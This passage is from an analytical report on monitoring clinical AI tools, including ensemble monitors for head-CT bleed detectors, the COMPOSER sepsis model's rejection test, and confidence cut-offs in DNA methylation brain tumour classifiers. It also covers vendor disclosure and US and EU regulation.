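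If a monitor receives only the AI's yes or no, every "bleed" output looks the same, so the hospital can at best attach one figure to all of them, such as the share that turned out to be right in its own records. To give them different figures, the monitor has to process the scans.

Three of the four bleed detectors in the Seoul comparison give a probability, so a hospital that uses one of those three could set up conformal prediction with its own labelled scans and no help from the vendor. Fang and colleagues therefore overstate the problem in their 2025 paper when they write that all FDA-cleared radiology models in clinical use are black boxes and that no technique exists to monitor them in real time. Their objection is much stronger for methods that need embeddings or weights.

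### How much vendors disclose about training data

Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024), in *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, examined 14 radiology products sold in Europe, all in a medium-to-high risk class. They searched vendors' websites, the EU's device database and open-access papers with a company co-author, then scored each product on 55 questions. Scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%. The table shows how many products had at least partial public information on each item.

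| Item | Products, out of 14 |
| --- | --- |
| What input the product takes | 14 |
| Where the training data came from | 5 |
| Number of training cases in each class | 5 |
| When the training data were collected | 3 |
| How people labelled the training data | 3 |
| Which scanners or other devices produced them | 2 |

A hospital could therefore find out for at most two products whether they were trained on images like those from its own scanner. The counts may understate what a buyer can learn, because Fehr and colleagues spent no more than ten minutes on each vendor's website, and vendors may tell customers more than they tell the public. The researchers took the product list in January 2023, so some vendors may have published more since. They also dropped a question on whether researchers or regulators can access the training data, because they did not consider such access necessary for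 trustworthy AI.

American documents also give little detail. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, read the FDA's summaries for all 168 machine learning-enabled devices it authorised in 2024. Only 49 summaries (29%) reported both sensitivity and specificity, while 73 reported patients' sex and 26 reported their race or ethnicity.

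*Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, an interview study from a European research network, lists questions potential users have for vendors, including what data went into the application. It suggests that vendors report the size of the training set and the patients' sex and ethnicity. These facts would help a hospital judge whether the training patients resemble its own, but nobody can calculate an embedding or a distance from them.

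### Five networks that check a closed product

The ensembled monitoring model (EMM), which Fang and colleagues built at Stanford, works without the vendor's data, weights or scores. It consists of five networks with different designs that do the same task as the product. The researchers started each network from weights learned on everyday photographs and trained it separately on the 18,370 head CTs from the RSNA collection.

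The product and the five networks process each new scan independently. Each network returns "bleed" or "no bleed", and the monitor counts how many of the five answers match the product's. It then turns the count into a colour that shows the radiologist how much to trust the output compared with usual.

| Product's output | Green: more trust | Yellow: about the same | Red: less trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
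| "Bleed" | All 5 agree | 3 or 4 agree | 0, 1 or 2 agree |
| "No bleed" | All 5 agree | 1 to 4 agree | None agrees |

The rule for "no bleed" is stricter because most such outputs are right, and a looser rule would produce many needless reviews.

Fang and colleagues tested EMM on 2,919 head CTs from their own institution, of which 1,315 (45%) showed a bleed. The primary model was the FDA-cleared yes-or-no detector.

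| | Product right | Product wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All five networks agreed with the product | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one network disagreed | 848 | 454 |

The product made 592 errors. The breakdown by type of output implies that 532 were missed bleeds and 60 were false alarms, so the product found about 60% of the bleeds. At least one network disagreed with the product on 454 of the errors (77%), but at least one also disagreed on 848 correct outputs. If a monitor flagged every disagreement, about a third of the flagged outputs would be errors. The red category is narrower and catches fewer errors.

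### Gains and false alarms

The researchers resampled the scans so that 30%, 15% or 5% showed a bleed, to imitate different hospital settings. They assumed that a radiologist reviews every red output and corrects every wrong one. The gain is the resulting increase in accuracy relative to the product's accuracy alone. A false alarm is a red output that was correct.

| Prevalence of bleeds | "Bleed" outputs: gain | "Bleed" outputs: false alarms | "No bleed" outputs: gain | "No bleed" outputs: false alarms |
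| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

Fang and colleagues conclude that the gain on "bleed" outputs clearly outweighs the false alarms at every prevalence, but that the gain on "no bleed" outputs does so only at 30% prevalence. However, these percentages have different denominators. The gain is the number of outputs a radiologist corrects divided by the number of outputs of that type that were already right. The false alarm rates appear to be a share of all scans, including those with the other output. A gain of 4.7% and a false alarm rate of 0.89% can therefore describe about the same number of patients.

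The next table uses the product's sensitivity and specificity on the Stanford scans to convert the published percentages into approximate counts per 10,000 scans, which are easier to compare.

| Prevalence of bleeds | Product's false alarms that turn red | Right "bleed" outputs that turn red | Missed bleeds that turn red | Right "no bleed" outputs that turn red |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 80 of 260 | 90 | 230 of 1,210 | 110 |
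| 15% | 100 of 320 | 45 | 110 of 610 | 130 |
| 5% | 110 of 360 | 14 | 40 of 200 | 140 |

EMM is most impressive on "bleed" outputs at 5% prevalence, where nearly nine in ten red flags mark a false alarm by the product. At 30% prevalence, only about half do. For "no bleed" outputs at 5% prevalence, about one red flag in five marks a missed bleed. Fang and colleagues consider this an unfavourable trade-off, but a radiologist might gladly recheck four scans without a bleed to find one missed bleed. At every prevalence, EMM catches about a third of the product's false alarms and a fifth of its missed bleeds.

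In their results, Fang and colleagues link the three prevalences to emergency, in-patient and out-patient care, in that order, but the counts in their methods are 34.8% for in-patients, 9.1% for out-patients and 6.5% for emergency patients. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* repeats the claim that flags on "no bleed" outputs are useful at the prevalence typical of emergency departments. By the hospital's counts, 30% is closer to the prevalence in its in-patient wards, and the prevalence in its emergency unit is closer to 5%.

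These gains are probably somewhat optimistic. Radiologists do not correct every error they review. The researchers also chose the colour rules by looking at the product's accuracy at each level of agreement, and they describe no separate set of scans for this purpose. There are only six levels of agreement, which limits how closely the rules could fit chance patterns. But the results for "bleed" outputs depend on 60 false alarms, about 19 of which turned red, so small changes in the rules could matter there.

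*npj Digital Medicine* published the study in October 2025. Carey's *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model* reports much the same main results from the published version, including a gain of up to 38.57% on "bleed" outputs and a false alarm rate below 1%.

EMM does not seem to have run on live patients yet. Stanford Medicine's *Stanford Radiology AI Development and Evaluation Lab Announces Strategic Partnership* describes an agreement between the laboratory behind EMM and Radiology Partners, a large American radiology practice. They plan to develop continuous monitoring together, but the announcement gives no results from EMM in use.

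### When all five networks are wrong too

In 138 of the product's 592 errors (23%), all five networks agreed with the wrong answer, and EMM marked the output green. These errors comprised 117 missed bleeds and 21 false alarms, and most involved extremely faint bleeds or features that look like blood on a CT. In a separate analysis of 281 scans, bleed volume was the strongest predictor of full agreement on "bleed" outputs. EMM therefore tends to be least useful for small bleeds, which commercial detectors also often miss.

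The networks' errors are evidently not independent. All five missed the same 117 (22%) of the 532 bleeds that the product missed. If their errors on those scans were independent, each network would have had to miss about 74% of the bleeds for all five to miss 22%. More likely, some bleeds are hard for any network trained on this kind of data, while others are fairly easy.

A green output is still safer than an average one. At 5% prevalence, about 2.2% of all "no bleed" outputs would be missed bleeds, compared with about 0.9% of the green ones. But radiologists may relax too much when they see green. Fang and colleagues are particularly concerned about this false confidence, and suggest training the networks on artificial scans of difficult cases. That might help if the bleeds are rare in the training data, but not if they are too faint to show on the scan.

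### Whether other data can replace the vendor's

EMM can work without access to the product's training data, but it needs thousands of other labelled scans. When the researchers increased the training set from 918 scans to 18,370, the networks generally became better at detecting the product's errors, though the improvement slowed after about 10,000 scans.

More data from the same source did not always help. In one comparison at 5% prevalence, small networks trained on 918 scans did best. Fang and colleagues suggest that large networks trained on the full set had adapted too closely to its 41% prevalence. If so, the monitor itself faces a distribution shift between its training scans and the hospital's patients. In their brief, they also report that EMM performed differently across sex, age and racial groups. They think this is probably because the training data included too few patients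 from some groups, or because the training and test patients differed.

To test what happens when the monitor and the primary model are trained on different data, the researchers retrained an open-source bleed detector on half of the RSNA collection and trained EMM on the other half. The results were broadly similar to those for the commercial product. But both halves came from the same hospitals and the same labelling process, so this was an easy test. Nobody outside the company knows whether the commercial product was also trained on the RSNA scans. If it was, EMM's five networks are less independent of it than they appear.

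A hospital can also use its own scans as the reference. Carey's *Model monitors radiology AI tools for potential failures* describes a later project by Camila González and others in the same Stanford laboratory. They collected 4,648 head CTs from their own institution and used a language model to extract the diagnoses from the radiology reports. They retrained an existing model that links images to text and used its embeddings to monitor a closed bleed detector. For each new scan, they measured the average cosine distance (which depends on the angle between two embeddings) to past scans that had no bleed and where the detector had reported none. A large distance suggests that the detector may have missed something.

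The product alone missed 206 of 567 bleeds in the test set, a sensitivity of 64%. Adding the monitor raised sensitivity to 75% at one threshold and 81% at another, so it found about 30% to 50% of the missed bleeds. That is a larger share than EMM's one fifth, but the studies used different scans and rules. The article describes the increase in false positives only as moderate, so we can't tell whether the monitor beats a simpler rule.

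This project shows that a hospital can apply a distance method to a closed product if it supplies both the reference cases and the embedding itself. The score then measures how unusual a scan is for that hospital, not how unusual it is relative to the product's training data. If the hospital sees many patients of a kind missing from that training data, their scans will score as familiar even though the product may do badly on them. But because the reference cases are ones the product got right, the score also reflects something about the product's behaviour, which a plain distance to training data would not.

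A hospital that uses substitute data doesn't depend on the vendor, but it still needs suitable data. It can choose data that resemble its own patients' data and update them when it buys a new scanner. But it has to obtain labels for every task it wants to monitor, and labels from radiology reports will repeat the radiologists' mistakes.

Cost could also be a barrier. Flanders and colleagues say that several image models could ideally adjudicate a commercial detector's results, but they call the cost prohibitive. Fang and colleagues trained their ensemble of networks on one server with four graphics processors, which a large research hospital could afford. But a hospital with 20 AI products might need 20 ensembles, each with its own labelled data and staff to maintain it.

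### Who could be responsible for monitoring

Each hospital could build its own monitors, but few have the staff of a Stanford laboratory. In their brief, Fang and colleagues argue that individual institutions cannot do all the monitoring themselves. They want policymakers to consider requiring vendors to enable performance monitoring before deployment. A vendor that sells several AI products would designate at least one core system to enforce safety standards across all of them.

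Vendors are the obvious candidates to build the monitor because they already have the training data, weights and scores. González and colleagues similarly recommend that AI models come with a set of methods for estimating confidence in each prediction. But a vendor has little reason to show customers frequent warnings that its product is wrong. It could also set the threshold so high that the monitor rarely raises a flag, and a hospital without labelled cases would have trouble noticing.

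Fang and colleagues suggest an independent regulator or certifying body, which could check the vendor's monitor without publishing the vendor's secrets. For radiology, they propose the American College of Radiology, which already accredits imaging facilities and is developing an accreditation process for AI. They want that process to include real-time monitoring. Since the College accredits facilities, a hospital could become responsible for monitoring a product whose vendor still won't supply a score, unless the vendor has matching duties.

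Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI, a nonprofit that evaluates medical technology, has an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use. ECRI is looking for American hospitals to take part. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, announced the contract on 18 November 2026 but gave no timetable, contract value or names of hospitals. ECRI's network for reporting problems with medical devices now also covers AI and has begun to receive reports.

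A framework for measuring how a device performs across hospitals and over time would help in deciding whether to buy or withdraw it. Nothing in the announcement indicates that ECRI will provide confidence scores for single predictions. A reporting network can collect only errors that someone has noticed.

### What US and EU rules require

The FDA's main advice on monitoring throughout an AI device's life, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), was still a draft in July 2026, and its recommendations are non-binding. In an agenda, the FDA put the final version on its B-list, the lower of its two priority lists. So Stanford Medicine's summary of the EMM study goes too far when it calls lifecycle monitoring a requirement that the FDA has recently emphasised.

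The draft covers what manufacturers should include when they apply to market a device. Even if the FDA finalises it unchanged, more detailed documentation would go first to the agency, and a hospital would not automatically receive the training data or any summary of them.

The FDA's final guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a manufacturer can have planned updates approved in advance, so that it can retrain a model without applying again each time. The FDA first finalised it in December 2024 and issued the current version in August 2025. According to González and colleagues, a manufacturer with such a plan needs a system that continuously checks whether the product still meets standards set before approval. Manufacturers do not have to submit a plan, though, and Almarie and colleagues found one in only 28 of the 168 device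 summaries from 2024. Many of those devices predate the final guidance, so the share may have grown.

In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The agency asked for views on topics including monitoring after sale, but the paper creates no duties.

In the European Union, medical AI is subject to both the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, and the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and is taking effect in stages. González and colleagues, describing the rules as of the start of 2025, say that the AI Act calls for continuous monitoring of a high-risk system's predictions, and that manufacturers must identify new risks and reduce them promptly.

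They find that neither the AI Act nor the FDA's guidance on planned changes defines how large a drop in performance counts as a deterioration. They also find that under the older system, no rule in either the EU or the US specified who should detect that a model had become unreliable. The newer rules give manufacturers more of the job of detecting this, but a manufacturer can't count the bleeds its model missed unless hospitals send it the correct diagnoses.

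González and colleagues say that both sets of rules emphasise transparency, and that users and patients should have access to information about a system's performance and the data collected for it. They suggest that manufacturers publish statistics on the training data. These statistics would fill many of the gaps Fehr and colleagues found, but would not give a hospital the embeddings or scores that most monitors need.

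For now, a hospital may have more success getting what a monitor needs through its purchasing contract. Schabacker wants suppliers to provide something like a nutrition label that describes who was in the data used to develop and test a device, and advises buyers to ask for this information before they commit. A hospital could ask at the same time for a score for each class, which many products must already compute internally, and for a distance to the training data. It could also ask the supplier to update the distance whenever the supplier retrains the model.

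## What is known from routine clinical use

Even the best benchmarks use stored cases. In a working hospital, laboratory results arrive late, staff rename scans, and clinicians may overlook a flag or become too careless when there isn't one. Tests that come closer to these conditions give stronger evidence of whether a monitor helps.

### Five kinds of test

The table runs from the weakest kind of test to the strongest.

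| Test | What researchers do | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrospective test | Run the monitor on stored cases | Whether it works on later patients |
| Test on later patients | Freeze the monitor and run it on cases from after the training period | Whether live data are as complete as stored data |
| Silent trial | Run it on live patients without showing clinicians the result | Whether clinicians would act on it |
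| Live use | Show clinicians the result | Whether care would have been just as good without it |
| Live use with and without the monitor | Use the same primary model throughout, but add the monitor only for some patients or periods | Whether other hospitals would get the same result |

The last comparison matters because a hospital may introduce a primary model and its monitor together. If deaths then fall, the primary model alone may be the reason.

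Nearly all the evidence on distance scores, fitted confidence and conformal prediction comes from retrospective tests, as does the evidence on Stanford's ensembled monitoring model.

### How hospitals monitor AI now

Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, searched for published methods of monitoring clinical AI up to November 2023. They found 39 sources, none from before 2019. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. Only nine indicated that anyone had tested or used the method in clinical care.

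Most of the sources that Andersen and colleagues reviewed covered measures such as sensitivity and predictive value, which can only be calculated when the correct answers are known. Three of the other methods compare the embeddings of new cases with those of a reference set, and one of these also uses scan metadata and the model's outputs. Andersen and colleagues list all three as described but not clinically tested. They excluded checks on single predictions when only the doctor sees the result, so their counts don't cover most confidence scores.

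Chow and colleagues also found little automated monitoring in their interviews. Only one of the 16 radiologists described an automated method, which extracted diagnoses from radiology reports, and statistical checks on a model's inputs were rare. Some departments ask radiologists to click a button to agree or disagree with the AI, but one participant said people tend to click on errors and not on normal results. Another said the vendor had offered no suggestions for monitoring. The researchers had approached radiologists with experience of AI or an interest in it, so ordinary departments may monitor even less. They also cite a 2022 survey in which 58.4% of 185 respondents did not compare the AI's accuracy with the radiologist's diagnosis.

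Practice does not seem to have changed much since. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes current monitoring as often manual, reactive and ad hoc. The service it proposes has so far run only in a computer simulation.

The Mayo Clinic uses development data in live monitoring. According to Cook and colleagues, its software raises an alert when a scan comes from a new scanner model or when a continuous value falls outside the range seen before. Staff can update the limits once an algorithm has performed adequately on the new values. These checks don't give a confidence score for each prediction.

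Cook and colleagues list usage counts, technical failures and staff feedback as the signals that prompted investigations, but not the comparison with development data.

### A sepsis model that withholds predictions

COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego (UCSD), has a monitor built on its training data, and UCSD's emergency departments have used the model in patient care. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) describe how COMPOSER works in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*. The model makes a new prediction for each patient every hour, and the data behind one prediction are called a window.

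1. The software collects 40 variables, such as heart rate, blood test results and age.
2. It moves older measurements towards the average, because they say less about the patient's current state. At the initial setting, a day-old value keeps 54% of its deviation from the average. Training then adjusts this rate for each variable.
3. A network layer converts the result into an embedding of 40 numbers.
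4. The monitor compares the embedding with two reference sets from the training data, one of windows with sepsis and one of windows without.
5. If the embedding fits either set, a second network calculates the risk of sepsis. If it fits neither, COMPOSER marks the case "indeterminate" and makes no prediction.

The monitor measures fit by cosine similarity:

similarity = (z · z_j) / (‖z‖ ‖z_j‖)

Here z is the new embedding and z_j is one from the reference set. Their similarity is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The monitor adds up the new window's similarities to every window in the set and negates the sum, so a high result means a poor fit. It then calculates a p-value, the share of reference windows that fit the set no better than the new window does. This is almost the same as the conformal p-value test for unfamiliar patients.

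Suppose each set contains 1,000 windows. If 30 of the sepsis windows fit no better than the new one, the p-value is 0.03, which is below the 5% cut-off, so the new window fails that test. If 120 of the windows without sepsis fit no better, the p-value for that set is 0.12. The new window passes this second test, so COMPOSER makes a prediction.

Cosine similarity ignores the length of an embedding. The embeddings (1, 2) and (10, 20) have a similarity of 1, although the second is ten times as far from zero. A patient with extreme values could therefore pass a cosine similarity check if their embedding points in a similar direction to those in the training data. The Mahalanobis distance would probably flag that patient.

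Shashikumar and colleagues chose windows for the reference sets by limiting how much data could be missing from a window and how wrong the model's prediction for it could be. They tried different limits and kept those that gave the best F2 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value but gives more weight to sensitivity.

### Why a 5% test rejected up to 28%

The 2021 study covers 515,720 patients in intensive care units and emergency departments at UCSD and Emory University Hospital. About 93,000 of them supplied the training data, and the rest supplied the test data. AUROC ranged from 0.925 to 0.953. The table shows the share of hourly windows that COMPOSER rejected.

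| | Intensive care | Emergency department |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Windows without sepsis | 24.6% to 27.8% | 13.6% to 16.1% |
| Windows with sepsis | 12.4% to 13.9% | 6.5% to 9.9% |

On average, COMPOSER would give an intensive-care patient without sepsis no prediction for six or seven hours a day. In the median test group, it rejected every sepsis window for only 1.1% of patients with sepsis.

A 5% cut-off should reject no more than about 5% of windows that are exchangeable with one of the reference sets. The actual rates were much higher, probably because the researchers had selected the reference windows for completeness and low error. Ordinary windows include many with missing data or poor predictions, so they aren't exchangeable with the selected ones.

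This effect can be large. Suppose the fit of ordinary windows is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the reference set leaves out the worst-fitting fifth. The remaining windows run from 0.2 to 1, and the lowest 5% of them lie below 0.24. The test rejects every new window below 0.24, which is 24% of ordinary windows.

This explanation is an inference from the design, but two details support it. First, Shashikumar and colleagues write that varying the tolerance for missing data let them control the rejection rates for the two groups separately. Second, rejection was above 24% for intensive-care patients without sepsis in every test group, including UCSD patients from the same period as the training data, so a change of hospital or period can't be the main cause. Using training cases as the reference instead of held-out ones may be a smaller cause.

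Comparing patients with cases that the model handled well may make the monitor more useful, because a rejection should be more closely related to error than plain distance from the training data is. But the published rates are split by sepsis status, not by whether the prediction would have been wrong. COMPOSER may also reject more windows without sepsis because doctors order fewer tests for patients who seem less ill.

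The model was trained on UCSD patients admitted up to 2019, and the study then tested it on 23,541 admissions from August 2019 to February 2020. AUROC was 0.940 in the emergency departments and about 0.95 in intensive care, almost the same as on earlier patients. This was a mild test because it covered only seven months at the same hospitals and ended before the COVID-19 pandemic had much effect on them.

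### Fewer false alarms, but for several possible reasons

Shashikumar and colleagues compared COMPOSER with an ordinary neural network that used the same number of input features. In Emory's intensive care units, COMPOSER produced 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour and the ordinary network produced 0.296, so COMPOSER produced about 85% fewer. In Emory's emergency departments, it produced 78% fewer.

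These figures don't show how much the monitor contributed, because COMPOSER also differs from the ordinary network in how it treats old measurements. To isolate the monitor's effect, researchers would have to run COMPOSER with and without the conformal test on the same patients.

A rough calculation from the published specificities suggests that the monitor's rejections alone probably do not explain COMPOSER's lower false alarm rate. In Emory's intensive care units, the ordinary network raised an alarm on 33.0% of windows without sepsis and COMPOSER on 9.3%, a difference of 23.7 percentage points. COMPOSER rejected at most 27.8% of such windows. For rejection to explain the whole difference, the ordinary network would have to have raised a false alarm on at least 85% of the rejected windows. That seems unlikely, since Shashikumar and colleagues point out that missing data can lead to a low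 risk score.

The reported positive predictive values are also puzzling. If false alarms fall by 85% while the model detects about as much sepsis, a much larger share of its alarms should be correct. But in the same units, positive predictive value rose only from 23.0% to 24.3%. If both figures describe the same alarms, true alarms must also have fallen by about 84%.

### Deaths from sepsis in two emergency departments

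UCSD first ran COMPOSER in a silent trial, in which physicians reviewed its output in real time and the team adjusted the algorithm. COMPOSER went live in two emergency departments on 7 December 2022. When a patient's risk score passed a threshold, the nurse who opened the patient's chart saw an alert and could notify a doctor.

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 sepsis patients from before the model's launch with 1,152 from the first five months after it. Mortality after the launch was 9.5%, against an expected 11.4%. The difference of 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5) corresponds to 22 additional survivors.

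The expected figure is an estimate of what mortality would have been without COMPOSER, from a statistical model fitted to the earlier months and adjusted for the season and for the number of patients, their age and how ill they were. Actual mortality before the launch was 10.3%, so the before-and-after drop was only 0.8 percentage points. The other 1.1 points depend on the estimate that mortality would otherwise have risen. Some rise is plausible because the live period ran from December to April, and sepsis outcomes tend to be worse in winter.

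The change was significant at only one of the two hospitals, a "safety net" hospital, which treats patients whether or not they can pay. The other is a specialist academic hospital. But care became more consistent at both, and 53.4% of patients received the full set of recommended sepsis treatments, compared with an expected 48.4%.

Boussina and colleagues had no comparison group from the same months and did not examine harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics. They do have a plausible mechanism, since nurses chose to notify a doctor immediately in about 55% of alerts, and those patients received antibiotics sooner.

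Even if the full benefit is real, it is evidence only for the alert system as a whole, because patients got COMPOSER's predictions, its conformal test and nurses trained to respond at the same time. Without the test, COMPOSER might have saved as many lives, or it might have produced so many false alarms that nurses stopped responding.

The main text of the 2024 paper doesn't report a rejection rate from live use, so a hospital can't tell from it whether the 14% to 16% found in the retrospective study for emergency patients without sepsis also applied to live patients. A higher rate would matter because the alert appears only when a score passes the threshold, so a patient whose prediction COMPOSER withholds would apparently look the same to a nurse as a patient at low risk.

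UCSD also monitors COMPOSER across patients. A dashboard compares the median of every input with limits taken from the training data, and staff check sensitivity and positive predictive value every two weeks. By the time of the paper, performance had not dropped far enough to require retraining.

### COMPOSER with a language model

Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, added a second check to COMPOSER. If the risk score is above 0.75, the system raises an alarm as before. If it is between 0.5 and 0.75, where false alarms are common, the language model Mixtral searches the patient's notes for signs of sepsis and of 18 conditions that resemble it. A statistical formula then ranks the conditions by likelihood. In this range, the system raises an alarm only if sepsis is among the top five and Mixtral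 finds a suspected bacterial infection.

The system ran in silent mode in the two emergency departments from May 2024. The table gives results for 754 visits up to mid-June, 139 of them by patients with sepsis.

| | COMPOSER alone | With the language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 25.1% | 58.2% |
| False alarms per day in a 20-bed unit | 16 | 4 |

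Unlike the earlier studies, this one compares results on the same patients with and without the added check. However, the scoring rule favours the new system. An alarm for a patient with sepsis counted as right if sepsis was among the top five conditions, but an alarm for a patient without sepsis counted as false only if sepsis was ranked first. Some unnecessary alarms may therefore not have counted as false, which would inflate the positive predictive value.

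COMPOSER kept its conformal test in this version, but the main text again gives no rejection rate. The study also included only patients with at least one risk score above 0.5, which excluded anyone whose predictions COMPOSER withheld throughout the visit. The results therefore can't show how many sepsis cases went unflagged because of the conformal test.

### A brain tumour classifier with a cut-off

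Pathologists use another AI system that withholds some of its answers. Cells attach small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to their DNA, and the pattern of these tags in a tumour reflects the type of cell it grew from. *DNA methylation-based classification of central nervous system tumours* (Capper, Jones and colleagues, 2018) introduced a classifier that identifies brain tumours from this pattern.

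*Practical implementation of DNA methylation and copy-number-based CNS tumor diagnostics* (Capper, Stichel and colleagues, 2018) describes the routine use in Heidelberg of a classifier trained on about 2,800 reference tumours. The classifier examines 10,000 sites on the DNA and gives a score to each of 91 classes, 82 for tumours and 9 for tissue without a tumour. The scores are calibrated and add up to 1. Hospitals can upload their data to a website and download the score for every class, which many closed products do not provide.

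A result counts as valid if one class scores at least 0.9. On the reference tumours, a threshold of 0.84 gave the best balance between sensitivity and specificity, and 0.96 gave the highest specificity. The developers chose a value between the two after trying some further cases. The scores of closely related classes can also be added together to reach 0.9. For example, if one subtype of glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, scores 0.60 and the other subtypes total 0.33, the sum of 0.93 is enough to diagnose glioblastoma.

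In practice, the Heidelberg team applies the cut-off flexibly. They would usually accept a score of 0.84 or more if there is no strong evidence against the diagnosis. In samples with plenty of tumour cells, they treat a score between 0.5 and 0.84 as a hint that needs further testing. They generally discard lower scores.

### How many tumours stay unclassified

In the original study, 977 of 1,104 patient samples matched a class, according to the website EpiGenie, leaving 12% unclassified. Several later series can be compared with this study.

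Drexler, Brembach and colleagues (2024), in *Unclassifiable CNS tumors in DNA methylation-based classification*, followed 1,481 patients whose tumours a Hamburg hospital had profiled in routine care. *DNA methylation profiling improves routine diagnosis of paediatric central nervous system tumours* covers 240 children's tumours from a whole population. *Methylation profiling and alternative classification approaches* covers 232 stereotactic biopsies, which are small samples that surgeons take through a needle. *Use of DNA Methylation Profiling as a Molecular Classification Tool* applies a newer version of the classifier to children's tumours in a middle-income country.

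| Series | Cut-off | Below the cut-off | Below 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original study | 0.9 | 12% | not given |
| Hamburg, routine care | 0.84 | 18% | 5% |
| Children, whole population | 0.84 | 22% | 5% |
| Needle biopsies | 0.84 | 38% | 9% |
| Needle biopsies | 0.9 | 44% | 9% |
| Children, newer version | 0.9 | 17% | not given |

The later series all have a larger unclassified share than the original study, even those that used the more lenient cut-off. The 17% in the last row leaves out 19 samples that the classifier identified as normal tissue. Counting those as unclassified would raise the share to 26%.

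The type of sample seems to explain much of the difference. Drexler and colleagues found that tumours scoring below 0.3 had a lower proportion of tumour cells than the rest. These low-scoring tumours also came from younger patients or had grown back after radiotherapy more often than tumours scoring between 0.3 and 0.84. The amount of DNA made no significant difference. Needle biopsies are small and may contain few tumour cells, which might help explain why a high share of them go unclassified.

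A larger reference set helps only partly. Drexler and colleagues ran the newer version, which has more reference tumours and more classes, on the 69 tumours that had scored below 0.3. It suggested a diagnosis for 46, but only 6 scored 0.84 or higher. *Methylation profiling in neuropathological tumors diagnosis* reports that the current commercial version includes many thousands of additional tumours.

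Patients without a clear result waited longer for treatment. In Hamburg, the median time from surgery to a treatment decision was 17 days for tumours scoring below 0.3 and 9 days for those scoring between 0.3 and 0.84. Among patients with glioblastoma, the wait for further treatment after surgery was 38.5 days for scores below 0.3 and 29 days for scores of at least 0.84. Median survival in these two glioblastoma groups was 12 and 16 months, respectively.

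Drexler and colleagues interpret this as harm caused by the difficulty of assigning a diagnosis. The missing answer probably caused part of the delay. The difference in survival is weaker evidence of harm, because the unclassified glioblastomas may have been different tumours. Only 32% of them had an extra copy of chromosome 7, a typical feature of glioblastoma, compared with 59% of those with high scores. These patients might also have received a wrong answer instead of none, and the study can't show which would have been worse for them.

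### Confident answers about unfamiliar tumours

A cut-off protects patients only if wrong answers tend to get low scores. The Heidelberg classifier's developers cross-validated it on the reference tumours, repeatedly holding out some cases and training on the others. It was wrong about 1% of the time, even without the cut-off. They expected many of these errors to score below 0.9 and had not yet identified one in routine work. But every tumour in that test belonged to a known class, so the 1% doesn't apply to tumour types missing from the reference set.

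Later studies found cases where a classifier gave a wrong answer with high confidence. *Enhancing the accuracy of molecular classification of pediatric CNS tumors* tested the Heidelberg classifier and one from the US National Institutes of Health on 96 samples from children, 11 of which contained no tumour. Both classifiers occasionally gave high-confidence labels to samples without a tumour, so a pathologist still has to check the result.

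Alom, Tran and colleagues (2026) collected 33 clinical samples of tumour types missing from a classifier's training data (*Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection*). The classifier, a neural network in clinical use, gave 14 of them a score above 0.9. A score cut-off can therefore miss unfamiliar tumours, but these figures don't give an error rate for routine care, because the researchers had chosen samples that the classifier got wrong. Alom and colleagues write that clinical methylation classifiers have no established out-of-distribution (OOD) check, although hospitals already rely on them.

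They tested five such checks on embeddings from their own networks. The best one finds the main direction in which each class's embeddings point, then flags a sample if its embedding lines up with none of these directions. With sarcomas (tumours of bone and soft tissue) as the familiar cases and brain tumours as the unfamiliar ones, it had an AUROC of 0.976, compared with 0.974 for nearest-neighbour distance. On the 33 clinical samples, the best check averaged 0.976.

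Telling sarcomas from brain tumours is a fairly easy test. The two collections were also measured with different generations of equipment, which could have made them easier to separate. But the equipment was probably not the main reason, because samples in the brain collection mostly scored as familiar when their tumour type was found in both collections. The test was retrospective, and the researchers list prospective validation and integration into clinical work as the next steps.

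## Turning a confidence score into a useful warning

A hospital turns a confidence score into a warning by choosing a cut-off and flagging every prediction that scores below it. Even a monitor that catches most errors can raise mostly false flags, because most of the primary model's predictions are right.

### The arithmetic of flags

Suppose a monitor catches 80% of the primary model's errors and also flags 20% of its correct predictions. The table shows the result over 1,000 predictions for two primary models, one that makes 50 errors and one that makes 10.

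| | 50 errors | 10 errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors flagged | 40 | 8 |
| Correct predictions flagged | 190 | 198 |
| Share of flags that are right | 17% | 4% |
| Errors among unflagged predictions | 10 of 770 | 2 of 794 |

Staff have to review about six flagged predictions to find one error by the first model, and about 26 to find one by the second. A better primary model therefore makes the same monitor less useful. The monitor's detection rate may fall as well, because the errors that remain are probably harder to tell from correct predictions.

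Suppose a monitor catches 80% of a clinical model's errors. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, the monitor can flag at most 4.2% of correct predictions if at least half of its flags are to be actual errors. If the model is wrong 1% of the time, that limit falls to 0.8%.

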